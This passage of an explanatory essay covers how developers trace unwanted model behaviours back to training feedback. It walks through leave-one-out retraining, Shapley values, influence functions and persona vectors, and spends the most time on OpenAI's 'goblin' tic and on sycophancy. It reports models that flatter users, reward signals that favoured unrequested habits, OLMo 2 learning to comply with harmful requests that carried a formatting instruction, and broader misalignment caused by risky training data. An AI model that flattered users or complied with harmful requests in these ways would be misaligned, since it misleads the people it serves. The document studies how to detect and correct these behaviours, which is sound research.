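
Once a developer knows what the votes reward, someone still has to decide what the model should learn. Community Alignment raters favored optimistic answers that left out criticism, by 12 points. That figure combines cases where such an answer may be what the person needs, such as when they are recovering from a setback, with cases where it is poor advice, such as when they are about to invest their savings.

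Format is an easier case because a preference for paragraphs is personal and harms nobody. Movva and colleagues let only the weight on that feature vary from person to person. With up to 16 conversations from each rater, this improved predictions of their other votes by as much as 1.1%. The gain is small, but the developer can choose what to personalize and leave out political agreement, whereas a method that adapts to everything a user rewards would include political agreement too.

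Another option is to ask the voters. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. We assume that class size mattered and the alphabetical order of the names didn't, but a standard preference model lacks this common sense. In their method, a language model gives reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 themes, and scores the options on each theme. After a person makes a choice, the system states what it has inferred, for instance that they love emotional movies. The person can confirm the statement, remove it or change its strength, and the system adjusts its predictions.

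In experiments where 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose movies, a preference model limited to these themes predicted people's other choices better than one limited to random dimensions. People's edits could improve the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting profiles of themselves. The themes captured about 14 to 17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, movies and wines, but only 6% among language models' answers. Neither experiment used language models' answers, so neither tested whether edits improve predictions for them.

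Editing could still help with flattery, because people may not endorse everything they vote for. If a user sees "you prefer answers that agree with you" and deletes that description, the developer has good reason to discount the pattern in the user's votes. If the user keeps it, the developer knows the preference is sincere, but must still decide whether to train a model to satisfy it.

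## Tracing a changed behaviour back to the feedback that caused it

Inspecting votes before training won't catch everything, so a developer will sometimes release a model with an unexpected habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. An occasional "goblin" does little harm, but a developer looking for the source of flattery would face the same problem with a behaviour that is much harder to count.

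### Retraining without one ingredient

The most direct test is to train the model again without one ingredient, such as a reward signal or a batch of votes, and see whether the behavior disappears. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. In this invented example, a developer has made two changes, A and B, and has trained all four possible versions of the model:

| Changes included | Sycophantic answers |
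|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| A only | 12% |
| B only | 13% |
| Both | 25% |

A alone adds 2 percentage points and B alone adds 3, so someone who had tested them separately would expect 15% from the two together. The other 10 points are an interaction, an effect that appears only when both changes are present. OpenAI suspected something similar when changes that had each looked beneficial separately caused GPT-4o to flatter people.

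Leave-one-out retraining starts from the full model. Removing A lowers the rate by 12 points, from 25% to 13%, and removing B lowers it by 13 points. The two drops add up to 25 points, although the total rise was only 15, because each includes the whole interaction between A and B. They are still the right figures for deciding what to remove, since removing either change would reverse most of the rise.

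To divide the rise into shares that add up, a developer can use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It averages an ingredient's effect over every order in which the ingredients could be added. If A comes first it adds 2 points, and if it comes second it adds 12:

share of A = (2 + 12) / 2 = 7 points

share of B = (3 + 13) / 2 = 8 points

With ten ingredients, leave-one-out retraining takes 11 runs, while exact Shapley shares take 1,024 (2¹⁰), one for every possible combination. A developer can instead estimate the shares less precisely from a random sample of the orders in which the ingredients could be added.

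Two training runs with the same ingredients can produce slightly different models by chance. Suppose the sycophancy rate varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The interaction combines the results of four runs, so its standard deviation is 2 × √4, or 4 points. An interaction of 10 points is then probably real, but A's separate effect of 2 points could easily be luck. To find out, the developer would have to pay for repeat runs.

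Testing single examples this way is impractical for a company with millions of votes. In one experiment, *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small language model without each of 50 examples in turn, from a training set of only 1,024. Everything was repeated from 50 random starting points to average out chance, which brought the total to 2,550 training runs. Some approximations need less computation, including In-Run Data Shapley, which *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes as estimating each example's contribution during training.

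### How OpenAI found the source of the goblins

OpenAI relied on its records to trace the goblins, and its account mentions no leave-one-out retraining. When goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4, staff looked at where they appeared and found them concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

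That alone didn't show that training was the cause, because the instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language. So OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. Comparing outputs for the same task was important because some tasks might have led to both more mentions of goblins and higher scores.

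The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the goblin mentions occurred without them. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. (For example, if the rate had risen from 1% to 3% with the instructions, it might have risen from 0.1% to 0.3% without them.) The habit had apparently spread from responses written with the instructions to those written without them.

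Reused text probably helped the behaviour spread. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never came with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex to curb this.

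The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit is strong but circumstantial. Only retraining without the reward could have shown how much of the habit it caused. OpenAI designed the reward itself, so the case doesn't show that a company can trace a habit to its users' votes. But the same comparison could work for votes. A developer could have a judge grade many answers to each prompt for flattery, then check whether the thumbs signal scores the flattering ones higher.

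According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic also found in 2025 that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI.

### Estimating the influence of a single vote

OpenAI's comparison identified a reward signal. To find the particular votes behind a behavior, researchers often use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. They work out how the trained model would change if the example counted for slightly more:

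influence of *z* on *f* = −(∇*f*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *f* is a measure of the behavior, such as the probability the model gives to a set of sycophantic answers. *L*(*z*) is the penalty on that example, which training is meant to reduce. ∇ is the gradient, a list of how a quantity changes as each of the model's weights increases. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average penalty curves, and so how much changing the weights would raise the penalty on the rest of the data. A positive influence means counting the example more heavily in training should increase the behavior.

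Suppose a model has a single weight, and the behavior rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in that weight. The curvature is 2. The example's gradient is −0.4, so training on the example pushes the weight up. The influence is −0.5 × (1/2) × (−0.4), or +0.1. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, each one counts for a thousandth of the total, so removing this one should lower the behavior by about 0.0001.

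For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to calculate, so researchers approximate it. The simplest method ignores curvature and checks whether the two gradients point in similar directions. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the penalty, which rarely happens with large models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations in *Under the Influence*. To confirm which sentences had taught a model a grammatical construction or fact, they trained small language models with and without the sentences containing it. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact itself. Simple keyword search can be competitive with influence scoring, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that benchmark results conflict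 on which is better.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to votes. They took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public data and flipped about 4% of the labels to favor the more sycophantic answer. They then trained a reward model and calculated which labels made it worse at judging 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective. The method rated a flipped label as more suspicious than an untouched one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels flipped to favor longer answers, the figure was 80%.

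A score that is right 71% of the time is still a poor basis for deleting votes automatically. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold that caught about half of the 625 or so flipped labels would also flag around a fifth of the other 14,375, so roughly nine flags in ten would be false alarms. The scores are more useful for deciding which votes a person should check first. When people reviewed the 100 labels in the original data that the length-bias scores ranked as most suspicious, they found 47 mistakes, compared with 13 in a random 100.

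Reinforcement learning makes tracing harder because the model writes the answers it will later learn from. A thumbs-up in the first week can make a phrase more common in the answers that users rate in the second week. *RL-IF* (2026) points out that most attribution methods assume a fixed set of training data, and tries to follow an example's effects through later rounds. OpenAI's goblins spread in a similar way when training reused the model's outputs.

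### Measuring a shift towards sycophancy inside the model

Persona vectors, a technique Anthropic published in 2025, measure a trait using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the average activations for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't. To check whether an update has made a model more sycophantic, the developer can compute the vector for sycophancy and measure how far the model's activations have moved in that direction since the previous version.

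The same vector, *v*, can pick out suspicious training examples:

score = *v* · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because an example teaches little flattery if it is no more flattering than the answer the model would have written anyway. A high score means the example would pull the model towards the trait.

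Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared persona vectors with influence functions on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Half of each training set was ordinary and half contained faults such as bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models and measured how "evil" or sycophantic they were. Persona vectors scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. Persona vectors also did better when the training data resembled the test questions, but were much less reliable when it didn't, as with the mathematical mistakes.

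The most accurate method combined the two by using the persona vector to define the behavior *f* in the influence formula, but it was about as slow as ordinary influence functions. A developer with millions of votes could filter them with persona vectors first, then run the slower method on only the most suspicious ones.

### Whether removing the flagged data fixes the behavior

An attribution method can flag plausible examples that had little to do with the behaviour, so testing it requires removing those examples, retraining the model and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports the best result with preference data. It studied OLMo 2, an open model that refused certain harmful requests until training on preference pairs taught it to comply when the request also included a formatting instruction.

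Goodfire's researchers compared the answers of the versions before and after this training, and averaged the difference in activations. They then searched 378,000 preference pairs for those in which the preferred answer differed from the rejected one in the same direction. The highest-scoring pairs mostly rewarded compliance with a harmful or explicit request. Retraining gave these results:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
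|---|---|
| Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Removing data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Once the researchers had built the vector, searching the full dataset with it cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge. Removing the 30,000 pairs it ranked highest also reduced the behaviour more than removing the same number chosen by either of the other methods, though those methods did better with the smallest removals. The last row suggests that a simple record of where each answer came from can be as useful as an elaborate score.

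Other experiments have been far less encouraging. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, by Rosser and Lee, studied seven behaviors that appeared after supervised fine-tuning of a later OLMo model. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods identified as responsible for each behavior and compared the results with random removal. Targeted removal clearly reduced only one behavior, refusal.

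Another habit was telling users that their feelings are valid, which is close to sycophancy. Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples paired words like "feelings" and "valid", and removing the most suspicious 10% of examples made no difference. Even training only on coding problems produced some of it. Rosser and Lee suspect that many of these habits belong to an assistant persona the model learned earlier, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work can bring it out.

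Their cheap version of fine-tuning used about 1% of the original data, and the resulting model gave usable answers only about half the time, so a full training run might respond differently. The methods did work when the researchers planted the cause themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which makes a model misbehave more widely, with 6,000 harmless ones, and used each method to choose half of the mixture for removal:

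| How they chose what to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained to recognize the behavior | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |

Influence functions found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples they flagged helped much less. Some bad examples evidently affected the model more than others, so a method's accuracy at finding bad labels doesn't show how much removing the examples it flags will change the model.

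In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four small models, aiming to change how often the models declined unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour consistently, and more than rewriting random examples did. Influence scores may therefore identify examples whose answers can be rewritten to change a behaviour, without showing that the original answers caused it.

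This fits Goodfire's finding that swapping the answers worked better than removing them. But both successes concerned when a model should refuse to answer, and refusal was also the only behavior Rosser and Lee could filter out. The evidence is weaker for sycophancy. Bhalla and colleagues found the preference pairs that taught a model to flatter users' physics theories, but their best remedy may have worked only by chance.

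A developer can also search the wrong stage of training. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out preference pairs that encouraged questionable fan fiction, the model still learned to write more of it. They then found many more such examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage.

### The records that tracing requires

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had kept the outputs from training, their reward scores and the personality setting behind each response. To trace a behavior to user feedback, a developer would need similar records for every batch:

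| Record | What the developer can check |
|---|---|
| Source, such as thumbs, side-by-side votes or typed complaints | Whether one kind of feedback favors the behavior |
| Date | Whether the feedback came before the behavior changed |
| User group and settings | Whether the behavior is concentrated among certain users |
| Weight in the combined reward | How strongly the batch could have affected training |
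| Model version that wrote the answers | Whether the model was learning from its own earlier habits |

The developer also needs saved versions of the model from before and after each stage of training. Without them, nobody can tell whether a habit began with the votes or earlier. Goodfire could study OLMo 2 this way because the model's developers had released the intermediate versions.

Keeping these records conflicts with users' privacy. A vote means little without the conversation it refers to, and people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles. A short retention period would protect users, but it could also delete the evidence before anyone investigates. OpenAI first looked into the goblins about four months before it decided to retire the Nerdy personality. If the cause had been in users' votes and the company had deleted its logs after 90 days, the earliest evidence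 would have been lost by the time of that decision.

Users may also delete conversations, and European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Once data has been deleted, the developer can't repeat the original training run exactly. The missing conversations also won't be a random sample. Someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may be more likely to delete the conversation than someone who is still pleased with the advice, so the remaining log would make the advice look better than it was.

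A developer can permanently keep some evidence that doesn't depend on private conversations, including the weight of each reward signal, the number of votes in each batch and the average score that a signal gave to flattering and candid answers. It can also store compressed gradients instead of text. Min and colleagues shrank each example's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, so 100,000 votes would take up about 26 gigabytes. But a gradient might still reveal something about the conversation it came from, so keeping it after deleting the text may not honor a user's deletion request.

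The developer could also ask a sample of users for permission to keep their feedback for several years. It could then rerun old comparisons on those users' conversations and delete everyone else's on schedule. But users who agree probably differ from those who don't, and may include few of the vulnerable users whose approval most needs checking.

### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can trace a behavior thoroughly when the developer publishes the model's training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with the open model Tülu 3, whose developers released all of its training data. The model sometimes denied true facts. For example, it replied that Benjamin Franklin hadn't invented the lightning rod when asked when he did.

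Murray and colleagues traced a model's denial of true claims to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts meant to make it less sycophantic. Around 250 of the prompts asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The correct answer always rejected the claim, so the model learned to reject questions of that form. Retraining with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions, made it deny fewer true claims while still rejecting more than 90% of the false ones. Removing the rest of the dataset also made the model less inclined to contradict people, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

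They also built a tool that can look for odd behaviour in closed models. It writes prompts with various combinations of features, has an LLM judge score the answers, and then tries more prompts like those that led to failures. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. This looks like the fault in Tülu 3, and the cause may be similar, but only Anthropic has the data to check.

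Users of a closed model can compare two versions on the same prompts while the older one is still available. This can show that an update made the model more flattering, but not whether thumbs-up votes, a new reward model or the system prompt caused the change. System cards help little because they mostly report tests of the finished model. Release notes could name the changes, but OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o update that it had included too little about them in its notes. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

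OpenAI's article on the goblins is unusually open about a mistake, but it came out more than five months after the company first noticed the pattern. It doesn't give the weight of the Nerdy reward or the data behind the percentages. Readers have to trust that OpenAI examined the other reward signals as carefully as the Nerdy one.

An independent assessor could check such an account without reading users' private conversations. The assessor could write a set of prompts, have the model answer each one several times, and ask the company to score the answers with every reward signal. If the signal based on user votes consistently scored flattering answers above candid ones, that would be direct evidence that it rewarded flattery. To measure how much the signal changed the released model, the assessor would also need its weight in training and, ideally, a version of the model trained without it.
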